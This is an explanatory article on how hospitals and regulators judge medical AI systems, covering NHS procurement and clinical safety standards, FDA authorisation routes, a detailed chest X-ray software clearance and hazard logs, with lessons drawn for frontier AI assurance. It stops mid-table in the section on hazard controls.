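# What evidence persuades hospitals to accept an AI system, and what frontier AI assurance can learn from it

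## Who in a hospital decides whether to accept an AI system?

Several people help decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe and worth having before a hospital uses it. A clinician asks for the system, a buyer runs the purchase, a safety officer looks for ways it could hurt someone, data protection and IT staff check where the data goes, finance staff find the money, and at least one committee approves it. A new AI system must pass through clinical governance, the committees and duties by which a hospital answers for the quality and safety of its care.

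The products vary widely. Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and other scans, or moves urgent ones up the queue. Risk-prediction software uses the patient's record to compute a score, such as the chance that an inpatient will deteriorate. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Chat and summarising tools, which run on general-purpose language models, condense records, draft letters or answer questions. Some AI tools deal with patients directly. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for AI that directs people to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. It is due to reach 200,000 people in its first year, and health leaders have questioned the evidence for it.

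Many hospitals already use AI. The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) takes more than seven million chest X-rays a year. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) reports that half of NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, had AI to help read these X-rays by June 2026, and that the government wants the rest to have it by 2029. A month later, Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reported that one in three chest X-rays in England was read with AI support.

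Frontier AI assurance is the work of giving others justified confidence that the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are safe. People who do this work look to medicine because hospitals face a similar problem. A hospital is responsible for what happens to its patients even when it uses an AI system that it did not build and usually cannot inspect internally. Hospitals also divide the checking among people with different duties and expect them to put their reasons in writing. Some of this may not carry over to frontier models, because they do many more jobs than a system that only reads chest X-rays.

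### Permission to sell and the decision to use

A regulator's authorisation lets a manufacturer put a device on the market for a stated intended use, which specifies what the device is for, who may use it and on which patients. The hospital decides separately whether to use that device on its own patients, with its own staff and scanners. The two decisions are easy to confuse because the authorisation comes with an official mark and can seem to settle both.

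The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) warns hospitals that the British conformity mark, a basic requirement for use in the NHS, does not necessarily mean that a tool is clinically effective or worth its cost where they propose to use it. For example, in 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for, assessed chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer that some NHS centres were already using. NICE found too little supporting data and recommended that, for the time being, hospitals use the software only in research or with money from outside the core NHS budget.

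In the same year NHS England, the body that runs the service nationally, launched a £21 million fund to put chest AI into 66 trusts. A product could therefore be legal to sell, short of evidence for routine funding and on its way into dozens of hospitals at the same time. This arguably wasn't a contradiction, since the fund was separate from routine funding and trusts that took the money had to report on the results.

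### One tool, from request to go-live

Suppose a radiology department wants software that flags suspicious chest X-rays. The Royal College sets out the steps the department should take. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what happens in practice. The study followed the NHS England programme through 51 interviews and 57 observed meetings and other activities. Some of the steps overlap, and their order varies locally.

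The department starts by forming a small group of imaging and clinical leads and technical experts, who declare any conflicts of interest. Before looking at products, they should agree on whether the software is meant to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones or to find cancer in particular, and whether it will reorder the queue or advise the person reading the image. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that hospitals should treat adoption as a change to a service rather than a software purchase. The group also records how many X-rays the service currently handles, how long reports take, and how many cancers the first reading missed, because without this baseline nobody can show later whether the tool helped.

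Next the group has to say what performance it would accept, using three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
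|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the X-ray | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is 8,910 out of 9,900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%, so the software is wrong about eleven of every twelve patients it flags. In a clinic where 500 of 10,000 patients have cancer, the same software would flag 450 of them and 950 healthy patients, for a positive predictive value of 32%.

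A department cannot work out how many false alarms to expect from a supplier's sensitivity and specificity alone. The Royal College notes that manufacturers do not normally supply that figure, because it depends on how common the finding is among the patients whom doctors refer. The figure matters because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan, and the department needs enough scanner time for these extra scans.

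The tender comes next. In the NHS programme, trusts bought through regional imaging networks. Only suppliers on a national framework could bid, and to join it they had to show compliance with medical device rules, data protection law and a cybersecurity scheme. Panels of radiologists, radiographers, chest clinicians and specialists in imaging IT and information governance scored the bids separately and then agreed on a winner. Panels included finance and procurement experts less consistently. The network chose the product for all its trusts but had no authority to sign contracts for them. In some networks a lead trust signed and the others agreed to adopt its contract, while in others each trust signed its own.

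The local reviews came after the contract. The trust completes a data protection impact assessment, which begins by mapping where each image travels. If the supplier receives personal data, or logs in remotely to fix faults, the trust also needs a data processing agreement. If supplier staff can reach the data from outside the UK and the European Economic Area, the trust needs a further agreement for international transfers.

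A clinical safety officer is responsible for the safety review. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* specifies a senior clinician with a current professional registration, and the manufacturer and hospital must each appoint one. The hospital can ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains, but it must still assess the risks of its own setting. It keeps these in a hazard log, the running record of ways the system could harm patients. For a system that reads X-rays, missed cancers and false alarms are obvious entries. Other hazards come up only on site, so a regulator could not find them in the manufacturer's file. At one trust that Ramsay and colleagues studied, the hazard review showed that the trust did not set access to the diagnostics system for each staff member, so untrained staff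 might see the AI's findings. The trust decided to keep a formal training log, and recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people come and go.

Meanwhile, IT staff connect the software to the image archive and to the system that holds radiology reports, then test it on old images. The Royal College recommends shadow mode as the standard next step. The software runs on live cases without clinicians seeing its output, and the department compares the software's findings with those of the human readers. Staff training uses the same cases, including ones the software got wrong.

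The last step is sign-off, for which each trust in the programme had its own meetings and forms. Many trusts would not or could not process another trust's forms, and some committees met so rarely that they held projects up. In one trust, the safety officer went through the hazards during an extended project meeting, and approval came faster. Once the software went live, staff had to read each X-ray themselves before opening the AI's result, and their own reading took precedence.

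### Who can say no

The tasks are easier to list than the vetoes. The last column of this table infers each party's power from what its approval unlocks.

| Party | What it wants to see | Can it stop the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical lead | An intended use that fits the department's problem; accuracy on similar patients; the likely effect on workload | Yes, early on, since a request without a clinical sponsor is unlikely to get far |
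| Procurement | A supplier on the approved framework; bids that answer the specification; scoring that will survive a challenge | Yes, if a bid breaks the rules, though it does not judge the clinical merits |
| Clinical safety officer | The manufacturer's safety case report; the hospital's own hazard log; a residual risk (what remains after the controls) that the hospital can accept | Yes, if the manufacturer's documents are missing; after the contract, the officer can stop go-live |
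| Information governance | A map of data flows; the impact assessment; agreements on supplier access | It can hold up go-live until the trust approves the assessment |
| IT security | A recognised security certificate; a safe connection to the hospital's network | Yes, for a missing certificate; a poor fit with local systems tends to mean delay |
| Finance | Funds for the licence, the evaluation and later updates; a business case | Yes, but much less so when outside money pays |
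| Governance committee | The completed reviews; plans for training, monitoring and reporting errors | It can refuse or postpone go-live |

The distinction between stopping a purchase and stopping go-live follows from the English rules. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Digital health technology compliance with clinical safety standards* (2025), NHS bodies must not buy a digital tool without assurance under DCB0129, the clinical risk standard for manufacturers, or deploy it without assurance under DCB0160, the standard for organisations that use it. The hospital's own safety review can therefore finish after the contract is signed and still be within the rules. An officer who then finds a serious problem can block deployment, but by then the trust has committed money and set a launch date.

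Finance staff can also lose influence over the decision because of how AI evaluations are funded. The Royal College notes that these projects usually depend on industry, innovation or research funding, so a tool may be in daily use before anyone has to justify it in a business case. HTN's *Framework for AI in London health and care outlines governance* (2025) describes a framework for London's health services, which warns that a hospital may keep a product that is poor value when the pilot has no clear end point or measure of benefit.

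### England and the United States

An English hospital can look up which documents it needs and who must oversee them. In addition to the two clinical risk standards, England has a national questionnaire for suppliers, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which covers clinical safety among other things. A shorter version replaced the old form on 6 April 2026, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). Hospitals should not adopt a technology that does not meet the two standards, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*.

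The same page describes compliance as "legally required", which slightly overstates it. Parliament has replaced the duty to have regard to information standards of this kind with a duty to comply with them, from July 2025. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health bodies still only need to "have regard to" the current versions, and that revised versions will probably come under the stricter duty. It also acknowledges that the standards do not deal adequately with AI or ambient scribes.

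Practice departs from the rule even more than the legal wording does. Researchers used freedom of information requests to ask NHS organisations about all kinds of digital tools, and 178 organisations supplied usable data on 14,747 deployments. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reported that about 70% of these deployments had no documented safety assurance. This means that the safety officer's veto in the table above often goes unused, though missing paperwork does not prove that a tool is dangerous or that nobody checked it.

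American hospitals have no national counterpart to these two standards. Federal bodies publish voluntary aids, among them a general framework for managing AI risk, and each health system largely works out for itself who reviews what. The results show up in *Hospital Trends*, which drew on a survey of hospitals by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, the share that held each of these parties accountable for evaluating it was:

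| Party accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one party. That could mean that several parties check the system, or that each assumes another has done so, and a survey cannot show which. Only about half of the hospitals replied, typically through a chief information officer, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy.

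Some health systems have built elaborate reviews of their own. Duke Health, in North Carolina, has set evaluation checkpoints throughout an algorithm's life, which *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* presents as a practical model. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, 22 of 36 respondents from research institutions described decisions about generative AI, which produces text or images, as centralised and top-down. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19 published frameworks that hospitals could use as templates, about half of them by North American authors.

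Where the software comes from probably matters as much as who sits on the committee. Of the American hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from the company that supplied their electronic health record. Such a hospital may never run a tender for the model, because the model comes as a feature of a record system the hospital already owns and staff only have to decide whether to switch it on.

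## What does a medical-device regulator's authorisation show?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may sell a medical device. Its authorisation shows that one version of a product passed a review for one intended use. Some reviews are much harder to pass than others, depending on how risky the product is and whether the manufacturer can point to a similar device already on sale.

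Medical AI goes through the same regulatory system as scalpels and pacemakers. Most AI devices are "software as a medical device", which performs a medical function without being part of a physical device. In a study of 903 AI devices reported by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, 664 were purely software.

### Three classes and three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Class I is low risk and includes bandages. Class II is moderate risk and includes most AI devices. Class III is high risk and includes implants such as pacemakers. Manufacturers in every class must register with the FDA, run a quality system and report adverse events. A product's class largely determines which of three routes it takes to market.

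Class II devices usually reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and compares the two products' intended use and technology. It also submits test results to show that its product performs about as well. If the technology differs, it must show that the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it declares the new device "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, and sales can begin. For AI that reads scans, testing usually means running the software on stored images. The route does not normally require a clinical trial.

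De Novo is the route for a low- or moderate-risk product that has no predicate, so the manufacturer has to show directly that the product is safe and effective. A successful request creates a new category of device, and later manufacturers can use the product as their predicate. Premarket approval, the route for class III devices, requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials.

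| Route | Which products | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly class II, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | Safety and effectiveness on the product's own evidence | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 |

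These counts total 1,614 and come from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), which covers the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The software company IntuitionLabs gives the same total for the list's update of 4 September 2026, and notes the FDA's warning that the list is not comprehensive. About 96% of the devices came through the 510(k) route, and about 76% are for radiology. None uses generative AI, and the FDA was still taking comments in October 2026 on how it might review products that do.

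The rules for AI submissions are unfinished. The FDA published draft guidance on their contents in January 2025 and aims to finalise it during fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The law also lets the FDA exempt types of class II device from the 510(k) requirement, and the Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology device had been candidates for exemption.

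*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 510(k) because a predicate may itself have relied on an older predicate, so a long series of clearances can rest on thin evidence for the first device. This is a real weakness, though a new product usually brings some test results of its own. It is easier to judge how much those results add by looking at an actual submission.

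### One clearance in detail

CXRDetectAI, made by NeurocareAI of Texas, analyses frontal chest X-rays from adults. It tags an X-ray "critical" if it finds signs of a possible pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make the lung collapse). Radiologists can read the tagged X-rays first. The software does not mark the suspicious area or send an alert, and nobody may use it to rule out a condition. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 8 July and published the manufacturer's summary of the evidence.

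The predicate was Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which looks for the same two conditions in the same kind of image. The manufacturer reported no notable technological differences between the products, but conceded that it could only assume how the algorithms differ because both are proprietary. The products are therefore equivalent in what they do, but the summary contains little evidence about whether they do it the same way.

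For the performance test, the manufacturer ran the software on 839 stored X-rays that it had not used in training. Three board-certified radiologists supplied the correct answers. The manufacturer set the pass marks in advance. Sensitivity and specificity both had to exceed 80%, even at the bottom of their 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in the sample. The area under the curve (AUC) had to exceed 0.95. AUC is the chance that the software scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

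| | Pleural effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the condition | 247 | 190 |
| X-rays without it | 592 | 649 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 96.4% (93.2–98.3) | 97.4% (94.0–99.1) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 93.8% (91.5–95.6) | 96.8% (95.1–98.0) |
| AUC | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| Predicate's sensitivity | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Predicate's specificity | 93.5% | 90.5% |

The software passed easily. It also looks better than its predicate, Lunit's software, but the two were almost certainly tested on different X-rays. In 2023 the FDA cleared a third product, Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE, against the same predicate, and the summary for that clearance contains exactly the same accuracy figures for Lunit's software. Both later applicants seem to have taken these figures from Lunit's own earlier test instead of running Lunit's software themselves. A hospital choosing among the three products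 could not rank them from these documents.

The Qure.ai summary does show the value of testing on separate data. About 74% of the training data came from India and less than 4% from the United States, yet the product reached an AUC of about 0.99 for both conditions on American scans.

The test set for CXRDetectAI contained far more disease than an ordinary queue of X-rays. About 23% of the images showed a pneumothorax, and at that rate about 90% of the software's pneumothorax flags were correct. If only 2% of a hospital's X-rays showed one, the software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would correctly flag 195 X-rays in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 314, so only 38% of its flags would be correct. The test cases were also fairly easy, since 167 of the 190 pneumothoraces were large. The software caught 21 of the 23 small ones, but 23 cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity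 for them precisely (the interval runs from 72% to 99%).

A hospital would probably learn most from the results by subgroup. Specificity for pleural effusion was 93.8% overall, but 81.0% on images from Fujifilm machines and about 75% on images that showed artefacts or medical devices. In an intensive care unit, where many patients have tubes and other hardware in or on the chest, the software could raise about four times as many false alarms per X-ray without an effusion as a hospital would expect from the overall figure. The manufacturer replies that the hardware looks like disease, that sensitivity stays high and that a clinician reads every image anyway. This is a fair answer to concerns about missed disease, but it is less reassuring about usefulness, because the software is only used to sort the queue and false alarms make the sorting worse.

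Only 17 of the X-rays came from patients recorded as Black, and the race of most patients was unknown. Seven of the 17 showed a pneumothorax, and the software detected six. The AUC for this group was 0.850, with an interval from 0.591 to 1.000. The manufacturer calls the result statistically fragile and points out that the software did well on pleural effusion in the same patients. Both points are reasonable, but a sample this small cannot rule out a real disparity.

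The summary contains no test of whether radiologists reached urgent cases sooner or whether patients did better. Its evidence on speed is processing time, which was about nine seconds for the cloud version, compared with about 21 for the predicate. Most of a patient's wait is for a radiologist to open the image, which the test did not measure.

### When the manufacturer changes the software

An authorisation covers a device as it was when authorised, and significant changes generally need a new submission. This suits AI badly, since manufacturers often want to retrain a model as they collect more data. In 2022 Congress gave them another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

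The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop, test and release each change.
3. An assessment of the changes' impact, including any new risks.

Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray tool wants to reduce false alarms on Fujifilm images. The first part of its plan would describe retraining the model on more of these images, for the same two conditions and patient population. The second would specify a fresh test set and a pass mark, such as specificity of at least 90% on Fujifilm images and a fall in sensitivity of no more than one percentage point on other machines. The third would cover what happens if the new model gets better on one machine and worse on another. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if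 it passes, and otherwise keeps the old version in use.

The same plan would not let the manufacturer add lung nodules to the list of findings, offer the tool for children or tell radiologists which X-rays they can leave unread. Each change would alter what the product is for or whom it is for, so the original evidence would no longer apply. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission.

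These plans are sensible, but they mean that the version a hospital's staff tested in the spring may not be the one they are using by the autumn, even though the authorisation is the same.

### Decision support outside device law

Some clinical software needs no authorisation at all. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

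1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

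The distinction between the first two criteria can be subtle. The guidance text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) classes a single blood glucose result as medical information but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device.

The FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued the new version without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

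The most important change concerns software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion and is legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, illustrated the boundary with examples like these:

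| What the software does | How the FDA treats it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to a cancer drug's approved label | Not a device | It meets all four criteria |
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | It gives one appropriate answer for a professional to consider |
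| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | A device under active oversight | The decision is urgent |
| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's own findings | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The radiologist has read the image and checks the draft |
| Drafts the same report by analysing the image | A device under active oversight | It analyses a medical image |
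| Analyses patient data and raises an alarm for possible sepsis | A device under active oversight | It gives a specific, urgent output |

Urgency matters because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor who has to act within minutes has little time to weigh anything else.

The FDA may therefore have reviewed one score in detail and never seen another that looks like it on a hospital's screen. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether its product needs a submission, and if it decides that none is necessary, the hospital has no clearance summary to read. This could well apply to some of the prediction models that American hospitals get from the suppliers of their patient-record systems.

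### How much evidence is behind the authorisations?

CXRDetectAI had no prospective study, which would have followed new patients from the start instead of using stored images. Recent reviews suggest this is normal. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials linked to the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found registered trials for 34 of them, or 2.5%. Manufacturers had posted results for 12, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Only three trials had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

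The true number of trials is probably higher. The researchers found registrations through links on the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so they could have missed trials that a page did not cite or that a university ran after clearance. They also searched the medical literature by device name, which would find some of these trials but perhaps not all. However, they would have to have missed a great many trials to change the overall finding.

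*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of 691 devices that the FDA had listed by 2023, counted those that reported any prospective data, whether or not the manufacturer had registered a trial. This looser measure gave a somewhat higher figure of 53 devices, or about 8%. Six devices had a randomised trial. Fewer than half of the devices reported a sample size, and the median among those was 300.

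A 2026 study of a single specialty, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found that 8.6% of devices had formal clinical trials and 68.6% had retrospective analysis of clinical data. The remaining 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. A 510(k) normally comes with the kind of test that CXRDetectAI went through, but a hospital cannot assume even that.

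Reporting by patient group is also sparse. In the 2025 study, the demographic characteristics of the people in the test were reported for only 31 of the 691 devices, or 4.5%. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, nine included results for any subgroup. Five did so by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. The CXRDetectAI summary is much more detailed than most, with results by age, sex, race, region and machine.

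Studies like these depend largely on public documents. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove that oversight was poor, since the FDA also receives reports through channels closed to outsiders. This is a good defence of the regulator, but it does not help hospitals much, because they can only weigh the evidence they can read.

### Britain and the European Union

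British and EU law also sort devices by risk, but government-authorised private organisations do most of the reviewing. A manufacturer of a higher-risk device must get a certificate from one of them. For most Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules and registers it. A Class I mark on software may therefore mean that nobody outside the company has checked it.

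This matters more in Britain than in the EU. The EU's device regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, where it needs outside review. British rules still follow older EU law, which leaves more software in Class I. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the UK commission's finding that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I and that this limits what anyone knows about their risks and benefits.

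Some products in Britain also fall outside device law. According to the same article, the British regulator has confirmed that ambient scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The regulator advises users of these products to consider what they need for safe deployment, which in effect leaves that decision to the hospital.

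The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, an EU certificate for medical AI depends mainly on the device rules.

### Is authorisation enough for a hospital?

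A hospital manager might reasonably ask why the hospital should check a product that a national regulator has already reviewed. Few hospitals could repeat the review. To match the CXRDetectAI test, a hospital where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax would need about 9,500 X-rays to find 190 of them. It would also need three radiologists to label the test set, and images from more than a dozen makes of machine. It would still have no power to inspect the manufacturer's quality system or make the manufacturer report adverse events. If every hospital had to run such a test, the total cost would be very high, and small hospitals would probably go without the product.

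This is a good reason not to repeat the regulator's work, but not a good reason to rely on authorisation alone. The regulator checks whether the product does what the manufacturer claims, on a test set that represents the whole country. The hospital's decision also depends on things that no test set contains, such as the number of radiologists on duty at night, because even an accurate flag doesn't help a patient if nobody is free to read the X-ray.

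A hospital can also answer some of its questions with little effort. For example, the CXRDetectAI summary shows that a department with Fujifilm machines should expect roughly three times the overall rate of false alarms for pleural effusion. A supplier is unlikely to lead its sales pitch with that figure, and a department that treats clearance as sufficient may never look for it.

How much a hospital can rely on an authorisation also depends on the regulatory route. Premarket approval comes with clinical evidence about the product itself. A 510(k) clearance usually comes with a test on stored data, and sometimes with less. When a manufacturer has self-declared its product compliant, or the product falls outside device law, the hospital's own safety assessment may be the first by anyone independent of the manufacturer.

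## How do a hazard log and a safety case argue that a system is safe?

A hazard log records how a system could harm patients. A safety case uses that log, together with evidence, to argue that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. England's two clinical risk standards are DCB0129, for manufacturers, and DCB0160, for the organisations that use a system. Both cover health IT in general, so a hospital can apply the same method to an X-ray tool that a regulator has authorised and to an ambient scribe that no device regulator has reviewed.

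The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and the British petrochemical, military and railway industries adopted them later, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the protocol for a study of AI in ambulance services. The protocol contrasts them with compliance-based approaches, which treat a technology as safe if it meets certain technical standards. Whoever writes a safety case instead has to show that the team understood the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough. This suits new technology, for which a good technical standard may not exist yet, but it leaves a lot to the writer's judgement.

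### The steps in order

The two standards follow much the same process. The organisation first appoints a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England, the officer's work may include running hazard workshops, assessing the evidence that risk controls work, and writing or reviewing the documents. The organisation then writes a risk management plan, which defines the system under review, names the people responsible and states how much risk is acceptable. Setting the acceptable risk early makes it harder to relax the criteria later to fit an unfavourable result.

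The officer then brings together people who know the work, such as radiologists, radiographers, booking staff and IT engineers, to look for hazards. Many groups use a structured "what if" technique, in which they follow the patient's route through the service and ask what would happen if, say, a result arrived late or appeared in someone else's record.

This step often goes wrong. White (2019), who was the business lead for both standards, argued in *Describing Health Informatics Hazards* that people do not understand well what a hazard is and that their descriptions rarely capture what could happen to a patient. For example, "server failure" describes a technical fault. "A doctor cannot see a patient's allergies and prescribes penicillin" is more useful, because a clinician can judge how bad that would be and think of ways to prevent it.

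The group next rates each hazard for severity and likelihood. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for sharing patient records, reproduces the five-by-five matrix:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
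| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Severity depends on the injury and the number of patients. One death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". A severe injury from which the patient should soon recover is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. The likelihood bands are defined only in words. "High" means not certain but very possible, "medium" means possible, "low" means the event could occur but usually will not, and "very low" means the possibility is negligible or nearly so.

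A score of 1 requires no further action. A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the organisation may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, so the organisation must eliminate or reduce the risk.

Controls can be changes to the software, new working procedures or staff training. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from a mental health trust in north-east England, has separate steps for comparing controls and for weighing clinical risk against benefit. The group then rates each hazard again to get the residual risk. The safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which concerns referrals from the NHS 111 urgent care service, covered eight hazards. Before controls, one scored 4, three scored 3 and four scored 2. Afterwards, one scored 3,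 five scored 2 and two scored 1.

The safety case report summarises the argument and the evidence, and the safety officer signs it off. The hospital's leaders remain responsible after the sign-off, because the standards make top management accountable overall for the systems an organisation deploys (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025).

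Work on the log continues after the system goes live. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a set of British health data specifications, is updated as new hazards and controls arise, and the clinical safety officer has to approve each version. For an AI tool, the hospital should reopen the log after an incident, a software update, the arrival of a new scanner or a change in the patients it serves. If the supplier releases an update under a predetermined change control plan without telling the hospital, the log will describe a version no longer in use.

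### From the manufacturer's file to the hospital's

A hospital's assessment builds on the manufacturer's safety case, which is the same for every customer. The hospital's safety officer starts with the hazards the manufacturer listed, checks which controls depend on the hospital, and adds local hazards. For example, a manufacturer might list staff training as a control against over-reliance on an AI result, but it can't carry out that control itself. Until the hospital has trained its staff, the risk remains at its initial level, whatever residual rating the manufacturer gave it.

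Contracts can require suppliers to provide usable safety documents. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026), a set of requirements mostly for suppliers to general practice and pharmacies, requires documents that let the deploying organisation make an informed risk assessment. The hazard log must show what happened to each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

Some suppliers also draft the hospital's document. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for a digital consent tool, leaves a blank for the hospital's name and presents the hospital's safety case as an addition to the company's own. Starting from a draft saves work and makes the hospital less likely to overlook a hazard the supplier already knows about. However, staff who start from a supplier's text will probably think mainly about the hazards the supplier thought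 of.

### One hazard in full

The numbers and the log entry in this example are invented. A hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 100 show lung cancer. New software ranks each X-ray as urgent or routine, and ranks 10 of the 100 cancers as routine. Radiologists read urgent X-rays the same day, but routine ones can wait eight weeks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software ranks an X-ray that shows lung cancer as routine |
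| Causes | The tumour is small or partly behind the heart; the image comes from a portable machine, and few such images were in the training data |
| Effect | A radiologist reads the X-ray up to eight weeks late, and by then the cancer has spread |
| Existing controls | A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray; the referring doctor can mark a request as urgent |
| Initial rating | Severity major, likelihood high: 4 (unacceptable) |
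| New controls | A five-day limit on waiting; protection for urgent requests; no ranking of images from portable machines |
| Residual rating | Severity major, likelihood very low: 2 (tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth) |

Severity is major because the worst plausible outcome is the death of one patient. If one in ten of these delays makes a patient lose the chance of a cure, and there are ten delays a year, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That likelihood fits "very possible" but not certain.

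Each new control needs evidence that it works:

| New control | Evidence |
|---|---|
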